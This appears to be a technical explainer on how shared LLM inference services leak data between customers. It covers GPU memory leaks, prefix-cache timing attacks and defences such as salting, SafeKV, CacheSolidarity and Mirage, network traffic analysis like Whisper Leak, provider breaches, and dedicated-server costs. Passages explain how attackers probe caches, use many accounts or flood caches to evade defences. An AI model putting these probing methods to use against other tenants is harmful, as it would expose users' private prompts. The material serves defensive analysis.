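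A GPU can also leak one tenant's data to another. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so the next program could read what the previous one had left there. On an AMD card, an eavesdropping program collected about 181 MB for each answer from a 7-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the answer closely. Like the Cloudflare leak, this flaw exposed data directly, and separate prompt caches would not have prevented it.

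NVIDIA's chips were not affected. Qualcomm and Imagination issued fixes, and AMD planned an optional mode that clears the memory and stops programs from running side by side. Apple fixed its newer chips, but an M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable at the time of disclosure.

### What confidential computing protects

Some providers offer stronger isolation through confidential computing, which runs software inside an enclave, a protected area whose memory the hardware encrypts. NEAR AI's *Don't Trust. Verify* describes one such service, which uses Intel and NVIDIA hardware to hide customers' data from the host machine and the cloud company. The hardware also issues an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software is running in the enclave.

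Running the engine in an enclave keeps out an administrator who tries to read the machine's memory, but it doesn't separate customers who share the engine. The engine has to decrypt all their prompts to process them, and it still puts them in one queue and one batch. A customer outside the enclave can still measure how long replies take. If the engine also shares its prefix cache, a customer can still test guesses at another's prompt.

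In the November break-in at NEAR AI, a flaw in SGLang let the intruder run code inside the protected environment, which exposed even confidential requests. This was not a side-channel attack, since the intruder inferred nothing from timing, but it shows the limit of confidential computing, which NEAR AI said "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". An attestation would not have warned customers, because the server was running the expected software, which contained the flaw.

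The intruder also moved from that server to other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories and settings from 18 AI agents that ran outside the enclaves. Logs exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed stored conversations or files in its chat product. It fixed the flaw on all its servers, replaced credentials and notified the users it knew to be affected.

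If each customer had used a separate engine in a separate enclave, the intruder who controlled one server could have seen only one customer's requests in progress. The account details and the agents' data would still have been at risk, because the intruder took those from other systems.

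## Defences that separate tenants without giving each its own servers

A bank can't run a separate engine for each of its 50,000 chatbot customers, so it has to isolate them within a shared one. Five proposals for isolating tenants in the prefix cache range from sharing nothing between them to sharing everything and hiding the signs of sharing. All five leave other side channels open, such as the effect of one tenant's load on another's replies.

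### One salt for each tenant

The simplest proposal adds a value to the cache key that differs between tenants. Addagada derives this salt from the tenant's identity $p$ with HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key $K$:

$$\sigma_p = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(p), \qquad h_0 = H(\sigma_p,\ \text{first } B \text{ tokens}).$$

Only the first block's key, $h_0$, contains the salt directly, but the engine computes each later key from the one before it, so a different first key changes all the others. If a trader sends the exact text of an adviser's letter, the engine looks up the first block under the trader's salt, finds nothing and stops looking, so the trader waits as long as for a wrong guess.

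The secret key stops an attacker from working out another tenant's salt. vLLM accepts whatever `cache_salt` a request carries, so the operator also has to check who sent each request and then set that field itself. On Addagada's test machine, computing a salted key took about 1.3 microseconds longer than an unsalted one.

Salts stopped all three attacks that Yan and Zhang ran against SGLang with a 14-billion-parameter model. Without a defence, the most successful of the three found its target 92.4% of the time.

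Tenants with different salts can no longer reuse each other's cached work. In *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), reusing an opening of 8,192 tokens cut the time to first token by a factor of 5 to 6.5. Each tenant now gets that speed only after sending the opening once itself. The extra copies also take up memory. Qwen3-8B stores about 147 KB per token, so 2,000 tokens of instructions take 294 MB, and a hundred active chatbot customers would fill 29 GB with copies of the same data. Salting preserves performance only within a group that shares a salt, although vLLM's documentation describes it as protecting users "without compromising performance".

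How much a salt costs depends on whose text a tenant would otherwise reuse. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured this in three collections of prompts:

| Prompt collection | Reuse within one user | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 7.06% | 25.49% |
| Multi-turn chat | 31.47% | 9.45% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63.10% |

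Pennas and colleagues appear to have swapped the two columns when they took their reuse figures from the same work, so salts may prevent more reuse than those figures suggest.

Sun and Xiao found a smaller difference in throughput. Their system, *Isonomy*, shares the cache and hides the timing of hits. At full load, it handled 4.1% more work than separate caches when users mostly repeated their own text, and 21.8% more when they mostly repeated each other's.

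The best objection to salting the first block is that much of the text it separates isn't secret. In a bank's chatbot, for example, every customer's prompt begins with the bank's instructions, and recomputing those for each customer protects nobody.

### A salt where prompts diverge

vLLM's developers considered allowing several salts in one prompt, so that users could share a document but not their questions about it. dr75 implemented the simpler design, with a single salt at the start. Addagada's KVGov, a proposed set of controls for shared caches, includes a compromise: one salt, placed at block $k$, the first block that may contain private text.

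$$h_k = H(\sigma_p,\ h_{k-1},\ \text{next } B \text{ tokens}).$$

Blocks before $k$ keep their ordinary keys, so every tenant can reuse them. Blocks after $k$ inherit the salt through the chain.

Suppose the chatbot's instructions take 2,000 tokens, or 125 blocks of 16, and a customer's own text takes another 119. With a salt at the start, the model has to compute all 133 blocks for a new customer. With a salt at the boundary, it computes only the last eight. On Addagada's A100, a prompt of this length took 149.6 milliseconds uncached and 32.8 cached. Adding the uncached time for 119 tokens to the cached time gives

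$$32.8 + 149.6 \times \frac{119}{2119} \approx 41.2 \text{ milliseconds},$$

which keeps 92.8% of the 116.8 milliseconds that full sharing would save. If the shared part were only 1,500 tokens of the same prompt, the figure would fall to 62.6%.

These percentages probably understate how well the method would work, because they compare it with a cache that already holds the customer's private text. The cache can hold that text only if somebody has sent it before. For a new question, the model would have to compute those 119 tokens even without a defence, so the boundary salt would add no computation.

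Addagada estimated these savings but did not measure them in a running engine. KVGov's security tests were simulations in which every cache hit took 5 milliseconds and every miss took 50. Salting reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 0%, but Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from the way the simulation works. The simulation is more informative about a weaker defence, emptying the cache at the end of each session, which still let two of the attacks succeed in 19.5% and 9.8% of trials.

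Someone also has to decide which blocks tenants will share unsalted. Addagada argues that leaving these blocks unsalted tells an attacker nothing, because every tenant's request hits them anyway. That is true only if all tenants already have the text. If the company with 400 law firms as customers treated a draft contract as shared text, a lawyer could again check whether another firm had uploaded it. An application's instructions may be secret too, and Addagada notes that they often contain a company's internal policies.

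Setting the boundary between the shared and private parts of a prompt one block too late exposes a secret, and setting it too early makes the server recompute text it could have reused. An application that puts the customer's name before its instructions can't share anything until its developers move the instructions to the front.

Addagada suggests that the operator could use a scanner to set the boundary at the first block that contains personal data. The protection would then depend on how accurately the scanner detects that data.

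### Sorting secrets from shareable text

Chu and colleagues built SafeKV, a modified version of SGLang that relies on such a scanner. It marks every new block as private to the user who created it, then checks the text in the background:

1. Rules look for fixed patterns such as email addresses and telephone numbers.
2. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, looks for private information that the rules can't recognise.
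3. If the small model is unsure, the large model that serves customers checks the text together with the recent conversation.

Text that passes becomes available to everyone. A slow check doesn't delay the reply, only the moment when other users can reuse the block.

The chance that SafeKV shares a secret is the product of the three miss rates,

$$P_{\text{leak}} = \alpha_1\,\alpha_2\,\alpha_3,$$

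where each rate counts only the secrets that the earlier checks missed. If the rules miss 60% of secrets, the small model misses 3% of those and the large model misses 10% of the rest, SafeKV shares 0.18% of all secrets. But the large model sees only the cases that the small one finds doubtful, fewer than 8% of requests in the tests. When the small model is confidently wrong, nothing else checks the text, so the third rate is effectively 100%. If that were true of all its mistakes, the leak in this example would be ten times larger. The small model was about 97% accurate on simple prompts but only about 50% accurate on longer ones where the context mattered.

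The tests ran on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs with models as large as DeepSeek-R1. In over 94% of the measurement periods on average, an attacker couldn't reliably tell cache hits from misses. SafeKV achieved 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches. In multi-turn chats with DeepSeek-R1, separate caches raised the time to first token by 118% over full sharing, while SafeKV raised it by 34%.

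When all prompts began with the same 8,192 tokens of instructions, a simpler rule that shared the instructions and kept everything else separate was slightly faster than SafeKV. A salt at a fixed boundary would do the same, so this is some evidence from a running engine that Addagada's idea works.

If SafeKV misses a secret, other users get an ordinary cache hit on it. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV for vLLM, because its code isn't public, and found that it missed the secrets in 3.05% of prompts. One of those prompts was "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals an illness without naming it. A scanner for personal data would also miss a company's name in a letter, even though that name is what the merger advisers need to keep secret. The bank could add takeover targets to a list of forbidden words, but it would have to update the list with every deal.

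SafeKV's second safeguard monitors the use of each shared block and makes the block private again if the pattern looks suspicious. It divides the number of users by the number of hits, but the paper is inconsistent about which ratios are suspicious. The design description flags a high ratio if only one person used the block before, while the security analysis flags a low one. One account that repeats a probe lowers the ratio, and many accounts that probe once each raise it, so either rule alone would miss one of these attacks. Both rules also react only after somebody has hit the block, which is too late if the attacker needed the result of only one probe.

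### Isolation after the first reuse

CacheSolidarity, the system that Pennas and colleagues built on vLLM, doesn't examine the text at all. It records who created each block and adds a flag when somebody else reuses it. At the bank it would work like this:

1. An adviser sends the standard letter with one company's name and becomes the owner of all its blocks.
2. A second adviser sends the letter with another name. The engine reuses the blocks they have in common, flags the last of them, and stores the rest of the second letter separately.
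3. A trader sends the letter with the first company's name. The engine reuses the text up to the flagged block. The next block belongs to the first adviser, so the engine stops there, and the model computes the rest.

The trader waits as long for a response to a correct guess as to a wrong one. CacheSolidarity found the boundary from the point where the two advisers' letters diverged, whereas Addagada wants an operator to choose it. Each adviser can still reuse their own letters in full.

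The rule also blocks some harmless sharing. Suppose many employees ask questions about the same few manuals, and each prompt starts with the same instructions. Once two employees have opened different manuals, the system flags the end of the instructions. A third employee who opens one of those manuals then can't reuse its cached data, although the manual contains nothing private.

CacheSolidarity still kept most of the benefit in tests with ten users who each sent 100 requests. It increased cache reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30% compared with separate caches. Averaged over five mixes of requests, it stayed within 5 to 10% of unrestricted sharing. It gained nothing when users had no text in common.

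Pennas and colleagues prove that an attacker's hits and misses don't depend on the text in other users' blocks, except in two cases. One is when a secret is in the first block of a prompt, because there is no earlier block to flag. The other is when the first person to reuse the victim's text guesses correctly, because the flag appears only after that reuse.

The CacheSolidarity paper reports that its system protects 96.12% of prompts with personal data, averaged over four prompt collections. In the rest, either the secret was in the first block (0.64%) or an attacker's model guessed it on the first try (3.24%). The second figure depends on who is guessing. The attacker's model was BERT, an old and small language model with no knowledge of the victim. A colleague who already suspects which company the advisers are working on would guess correctly much more often.

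CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection when the server is so busy that hit and miss times overlap. In the researchers' test, some attacks succeeded until they set the overlap required for switching off to about 60%, yet they suggest 20 to 40% for services that need fast replies. Even when the times overlap, an attacker may be able to average many replies or read the count of cached tokens, so an operator that reports this count should leave the protection on. Pennas and colleagues say that for absolute security, "full cache isolation is the only reliable approach".

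### Delaying replies to imitate a miss

Yan and Zhang's Mirage lets all tenants share the whole cache and is designed to hide which requests hit it. It counts how many different continuations each user sends after a sensitive opening, such as a patient's record. The first gets a reply at normal speed, but if the same user soon sends a second, Mirage starts delaying that user's replies for that opening so that each takes at least as long as nearly all recent cache misses did.

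Delaying only the first token would reveal the hit, because the tokens generated in the meantime would then arrive in a burst. Mirage therefore delays every token by the same amount. It also shuffles replies to simultaneous guesses so that their order reveals nothing. The GPU can work on other requests during the delay.

Counting continuations makes sense because an attacker who wants to reconstruct a secret has to try many of them. Let $H(S \mid P)$ be the uncertainty about the secret $S$, in bits, for someone who knows the opening $P$, and let $C$ be the most bits that one probe can reveal. To be certain of the secret, the attacker needs at least

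$$k \ge \frac{H(S \mid P)}{C}$$

probes. In other words, the probes together have to supply all the information that the attacker lacks. A random eight-digit account number contains 26.6 bits, so finding it takes at least 27 yes-or-no answers. A real attack would need far more, because each guess tests one number and the answer is nearly always no.

Once the delays begin, $C$ becomes much smaller. Yan and Zhang trained a classifier to tell delayed hits from misses, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. They convert this to at most 0.06 bits per probe, or about 17 probes per bit. Classifiers that also used the gaps between tokens scored up to 0.63 on the largest model. The same conversion gives 0.26 bits per probe, or about four probes per bit, so the protection there may be noticeably weaker.

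A shorter delay was not enough. When Mirage gave each hit a delay drawn from the range of ordinary misses, the average delay fell from 35 to 10 milliseconds, but the classifier's score rose to 0.67.

For the main evaluation, Yan and Zhang wrote 500 medical prompts using public lists of names and health questions. They ran three published types of attack on three models. The table shows how often each attack succeeded without a defence and with Mirage.

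| Attack | Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the next token from reply times | 6.2% → 0.0% | 33.4% → 0.0% | 92.4% → 0.2% |
| Guess a name and illness from reply times | 0.0% → 0.0% | 34.2% → 0.4% | 59.4% → 0.4% |
| Guess the next token from the order of replies | 67.6% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 0.0% | 68.8% → 0.0% |

The server handled one request at a time and matched prompts token by token, both of which helped the attacker. Mirage worked equally well with batches of 16. The researchers did not test models above 14 billion parameters or any that run across several GPUs.

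When Llama 3 received 24 requests per second, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many as separate caches, which reached their limit near 14 per second. With separate caches, the GPU had to process the shared opening again for every tenant. The gain would be smaller if the openings were shorter or tenants shared less text. In a test at 16 requests per second with 64 tenants sharing one sensitive opening, the first token arrived after 0.61 seconds with Mirage and 1.86 seconds with separate caches.

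Mirage may slow ordinary users more than these results suggest. Its published formula counts every new message in a conversation as another continuation of the same opening. A doctor who asks two questions about one patient would wait as long for the second answer as if the record were not in the cache. With a salt, the doctor's own earlier request would speed up the second answer. The tests of normal use would not have shown this delay because they consisted mainly of public prompts and single visits to a sensitive prompt.

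### Attackers with one question or many accounts

By default, Mirage allows one undelayed reply, and from its timing the attacker can tell whether the guess hit the cache and roughly how much of it matched. This matters little if the secret is a page of free text, because one guess is very unlikely to be right. But a clerk who wants to know whether anyone has looked up a particular account needs only one probe, because the answer is yes or no. An operator can disallow the undelayed reply, but Mirage then delays every reply about sensitive text. In the tests with Llama 3, this raised the time to first token from 150 to 417 milliseconds for a user who had done nothing suspicious.

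With CacheSolidarity, the clerk's success depends on how often the form is used. If several colleagues have already looked up other accounts, the end of the standard text carries a flag and the clerk learns nothing. On a rarely used form, the clerk may be the first person after the investigator to send that text, so a correct guess gets a fast reply. Flags disappear when the engine evicts the blocks, so the clerk could also try to create this situation by flooding the cache with unrelated requests and hoping that the investigator is the next person to use the form.

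Extra accounts don't help against CacheSolidarity, because the first wrong guess flags the block for everybody. A thousand accounts together get one guess.

Multiple accounts help an attacker a great deal against Mirage, which pools the counts of anonymous visitors but keeps a separate count for each signed-in user. An attacker with 300 accounts can check a list of 300 customers without being delayed. Yan and Zhang considered an attacker who uses one account and waits between guesses until the count has faded. Under ideal conditions, this attacker found the right candidate in 76.5% of trials, compared with about 0.5% by random guessing. They regard the result as unrealistic because the victim's text would leave the cache during hours of waiting. An attacker with many accounts doesn't have to wait, but might succeed less often because the test allowed five readings per guess.

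A provider could pool the counts of all its users to stop this. Yan and Zhang tried that too, but Mirage then delayed 93% of harmless requests in a test where many users asked different questions about the same text.

### The limit on hiding cache hits

Sun and Xiao prove that no method of hiding timing can avoid this trade-off entirely. In their analysis, the benefit a tenant gets from other tenants' cached text can't exceed the leakage that the provider allows. When a reply comes sooner because another tenant sent the same text, any speedup large enough to be useful is also large enough for the tenant to notice.

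Mirage has higher throughput because the provider can still save GPU time on a hit. Sun and Xiao's queueing attack can detect that saving in the requests that wait behind the hit, and Yan and Zhang did not test Mirage against this attack. Their threat model also excludes token counts, so a provider that uses Mirage would have to stop reporting cached tokens and charging less for them.

Sun and Xiao recommend one salt for each trust domain, supplied by whichever application or gateway can tell the users apart. If a provider shares text across trust domains, they think it should make this an explicit choice and state what may leak. They also want researchers to test defences against attackers who use a few accounts, send one probe per secret and watch all their later requests.

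The most efficient safe arrangement for the bank's chatbot would be to share the instructions, if customers may know them, and to apply each customer's salt from the next block on. According to Addagada, current engines have no setting for this, so the bank would have to modify vLLM or keep a separate copy of the instructions for every active customer.

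## Dedicated deployments and what they still leak

A company that doesn't want to rely on salts or delayed replies can pay for model servers that no other customer uses. Providers sell such companies several products, some of which reserve capacity without separating customers.

### Four products with similar names

Reserved throughput is mainly a promise about speed. According to Microsoft's *Provisioned throughput*, Azure holds a fixed amount of processing capacity "exclusively for your deployment's use" and charges for it by the hour, whether or not the customer sends requests. Microsoft doesn't promise a separate engine, GPU or machine. Under Global Provisioned, Azure can route requests to any of its regions, so the reservation is evidently not tied to one machine. An optional spillover setting sends requests that exceed the reservation to a standard deployment, where customers share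 capacity. Databricks' *Reserve provisioned throughput on Foundation Model APIs* describes a similar product, with "dedicated capacity" that keeps speed consistent.

Reserved capacity may weaken one side channel, because other customers' load should have less effect on reply times. But it does not guarantee a separate cache, and a customer who buys it for confidentiality still depends on the boundary between accounts.

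A dedicated endpoint is a running copy of a model that serves one customer. Together AI's *On-demand dedicated endpoints* offers a "single-tenant GPU instance", and Modular's *Dedicated deployments* offers a private endpoint that only the customer's organisation can reach. The customer has the engine, its batches and its prefix cache to itself. These descriptions don't specify who uses the rest of the machine. Together AI prices its hardware by the single GPU, and servers often hold eight, so another customer may be using a GPU in the same server. Song, Cao and colleagues showed that someone using a neighbouring GPU can infer the lengths of answers, though mainly on small, lightly used servers.

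Renting a whole physical machine removes that neighbour too, but the provider still runs the network and the software that manages the machine. The product's name may not make clear what the customer gets. Finout's *Comparing Provisioned AI Capacity Options Across AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, and OCI*, a vendor's blog post, describes Oracle's dedicated clusters as "isolated infrastructure" with a minimum commitment of one month. That could mean separate GPUs, separate machines or a separate network, so a customer who needs whole machines should get that written into the contract.

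A company that self-hosts runs the inference engine itself, on hardware it owns or rents. If it owns the hardware, it shares no machine with other customers unless it connects the engine to an outside cache service.

| Product | Engine and prefix cache | GPU | Rest of the machine | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved throughput | No promise of separation | No promise of separation | No promise of separation | Shared |
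| Dedicated endpoint | Separate | Separate | Often not stated | Usually shared |
| Dedicated physical machine | Separate | Separate | Separate | Usually shared |
| Self-hosting on owned hardware | Separate | Separate | Separate | Private inside the company, shared beyond it |

### Caching with one trust domain

Prefix caching can stay on when every request comes from one trust domain, because a cache hit reveals only what a colleague sent. Together AI lists prefix caching among the settings of a dedicated endpoint. The engineering firm with its own copy of a model could also choose options that would be dangerous on a shared server, such as SGLang's token-by-token matching, cached-token counts in every reply, and storage that keeps prompts for a day.

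Strangers still share a dedicated deployment when the customer runs a public application on it. If a company builds a tax-advice chatbot on a dedicated endpoint, the provider can fairly call the endpoint private, because it accepts requests only from the company. But each of the chatbot's users still needs a separate cache salt, as on a shared service.

A chatbot's web page can also leak text before it reaches any model server, so a private server doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues audited the websites of 42 chatbot platforms in *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). Twenty-one sent conversation titles to outside companies that track visitors, and nine sent users' exact prompts. Many also sent users' email addresses, which let the trackers connect a conversation with a person.

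### What an observer on the network sees

An internet provider, a government or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can record the encrypted traffic between a user and a model server. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, hides the text of each message but largely preserves its length:

$$\text{size}(\text{ciphertext}) = \text{size}(\text{plaintext}) + C,$$

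where $C$ is a small constant. The observer therefore gets a list of sizes and the gaps between them, however many tenants the server has.

In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's answers and infer the topics of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Several providers have since padded their messages or grouped tokens, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes that attack as ineffective under current conditions.

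In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer can tell that a conversation is about one chosen topic, which is easier than reconstructing its text. Their topic was the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 questions on it and sent each question 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the replies and tested them on 20 money-laundering questions held back from training.

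Their score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The paper reports that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its results table shows only 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. Amazon's Nova Lite had the lowest score, 71.2%. Message sizes alone were usually enough for a high score.

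An even mix of topics is unrealistic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected how a classifier would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that it would catch up to 20% of those conversations with 100% precision.

That projection rests on little data. The published percentages fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the full set. If the classifier flags none of them by mistake, the projected precision is 100%. A single mistake corresponds to about 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, and at 10% recall the precision then falls to

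$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 4.3} \approx 2.3\%.$$

The paper gives exactly this figure for four other models, so a single false alarm separates the most worrying results from much weaker ones. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a summary for the public, warns that the volume and variety of the data limit these projections. An observer who watches one person over many conversations would have stronger evidence, because repeated flags are less likely to be chance.

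### Fixes that private servers may lack

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field called "obfuscation" to streamed replies and fill it with random text of varying length. Mistral does much the same with a field called "p".

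The researchers measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which such defences worked less well than on most others:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding, on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The fake messages double or triple the traffic. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk after padding. That seems reasonable when an observer is searching millions of strangers' conversations, because even rare false alarms outnumber the true ones, but less reasonable when the observer already suspects one person.

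A company that runs its own engine has no padding like OpenAI's or Microsoft's unless it adds it. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven common ways to deploy a chatbot or API and found full defences in only one, the large vendors' own chatbots. Applications built on a padded API can lose the protection. The application's server receives the padded reply, extracts the text and streams it to the user token by token, often with web software that has no padding option.

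They also ran Qwen3-32B on vLLM and tested whether an observer could tell which of ten medical topics a conversation was about. The classifier was right 91.6% of the time when a chatbot streamed single tokens and 87.4% when an API sent them in groups. Their full attack reconstructed conversations and recovered about 70% of the information on average. However, the prompts followed structured medical and legal templates, and the attacker could query the same application to collect examples, so free-form conversation should be harder to recover.

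Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tested ten open models on their own server with two H100 GPUs (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, September 2026). They sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each, from six categories such as code generation and mathematics. Using only the reply traffic, a classifier identified the category of unseen prompts 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The result confirms that the leak persists on hardware that no outside customer uses, although knowing that someone asked for code reveals much less than knowing they asked about money laundering.

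Software agents may leak more, because they call the model repeatedly in patterns that depend on the job. The same researchers tested teams of agents that all used one locally hosted model. About 85% of the time, they correctly identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing, such as contract analysis or clinical reasoning. With traffic from only one agent, they were right 66.5 to 78% of the time.

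Some settings that speed up an engine also make it leak more. In speculative decoding, a faster method proposes several tokens at once and the main model accepts some of them, so the number that arrive together depends on how predictable the text is. Schneier (2026), in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes a study in which an observer used such patterns to make inferences with 24 to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the method, compared with 2% for guessing.

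*Detecting Shadow AI* points out that these attacks need a place to record traffic and classifiers trained for each provider. A private server makes training harder because outsiders can't send it practice questions, although they can run their own copy of an open model and hope that its traffic looks similar. But if a network address serves only one company, the observer knows which company the questions come from.

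The simplest defence is to stop streaming and send each answer in one piece. The observer can then still see roughly how long the answer was and how long it took, but not the timing of individual tokens. Users have to wait for the whole answer, which matters much more for a chatbot than for an overnight job. Microsoft also suggests using a VPN for extra protection on untrusted local networks.

### The operator

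Dedicated hardware doesn't stop the people who run it from reading prompts. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing canary tokens, which are unique fake passwords, cloud keys or web addresses that alert their owner when somebody uses them. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the tokens exposed break-ins at three providers, theft of prompts and cases where services ignored customers' requests not to keep their data.

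None of the three providers knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them, and the earliest dated from mid-July, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. Resellers had also read prompts that passed through them. On 22 November, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew 125 endpoints from its recommended list for customers who want no data kept. It said that nobody had broken into OpenRouter itself.

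These were direct exposures rather than side channels. A dedicated endpoint doesn't help against an intruder with the provider's administrative access or a provider that keeps logs its customers don't want kept. Self-hosting removes the provider, but the company still has to trust its own administrators. Confidential computing can restrict what an administrator sees, but not what a flaw in the engine exposes.

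### What idle hardware costs

Suppose a company sorts long documents with a large open model and asks for answers of only a word or two, so nearly all the cost is in reading the prompts. It can use a shared service or rent a server with eight GPUs. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The server costs $32 an hour, or $4 per GPU, and runs for all 730 hours of an average month. This rent is an illustrative figure, not a particular provider's price.
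- It is busy 15% of the time and then reads 10,160 tokens per second, the prefill speed that Cloudflare measured for GLM-5.2.
- The shared service charges $1.40 per million input tokens, Cloudflare's price for GLM-5.3.
- Both options can reuse the company's own earlier text, so the calculation leaves those savings out.

The server is busy for about 110 hours and reads about 4 billion tokens. Its rent is $23,360, of which $19,856 pays for idle time. The shared service would charge about $5,600 for the same work. The private server is cheaper only if it is busy more than about 62% of the time, or 31% if the rent is halved. Together AI likewise says its dedicated servers are cheaper than paying by the token "at high utilization".

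The company also gives up any savings on text that other customers have already sent, but only if it leaves a service that shares its cache between customers, which the large providers don't do. In one of the prompt collections that Chu and colleagues studied, such text made up about a quarter of the total. If a shared service charged a tenth of the normal price for it, the bill would fall by another $1,260, to about $4,340, and the private server would have to be busy 81% of the time to compete. Processing the extra text on the private server adds no rent because the GPUs would otherwise be idle, but it does delay replies.

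Switching the server off when it is idle reduces the waste. Together AI charges by the minute while an endpoint is running. If all the work fits into ten hours on each of 22 working days, the rent drops to $7,040, only about a quarter more than the shared service would cost without the savings from other customers' text. But the cache in GPU memory is empty each morning, and the same hardware may not be available. Microsoft warns customers who reserve throughput that capacity they release may be gone when they want it back.

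### Shared or private for sensitive work

The best argument for dedicated servers is that they protect against leaks between customers caused by faults nobody has found yet, as the bug behind Cloudflare's leak once was. The customer doesn't have to check whether every cache, router and storage tier keeps tenants separate, because no other tenant can send requests.

That protection depends on keeping strangers off the server. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that researchers at Pillar Security set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. The attackers searched the internet for exposed servers, checked that they worked and resold access to them. Decoys attract attacks by design, so the figure doesn't show how many real companies lost control of a server. On a real private server, the reseller's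 customers would become tenants who could use the company's GPUs and test guesses against its cache. The company probably wouldn't have salted that cache, because it believed it was the only user.

A private operator also has to notice and install security fixes. Cloudflare's staff closed its leak within a day, while a firm that runs SGLang itself has to follow the project's announcements. The counterargument is that large providers are more attractive targets and that professional operators can also miss attacks. The three providers that Dragos identified hadn't noticed their own break-ins.

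The published cache-timing attacks were experiments on researchers' own prompts, whereas break-ins and software faults exposed real customers' data in 2026. A small firm with nobody to maintain a server would therefore probably increase its risk by leaving a provider with separate caches to run its own machine. A large bank's merger advisers have more reason to use their own server, because a single confirmed guess could reveal a takeover and the bank can afford staff to run the server properly. A firm without such staff can rent a dedicated endpoint and leave maintenance to the provider, if it accepts that the provider's administrators may be able to read its prompts.
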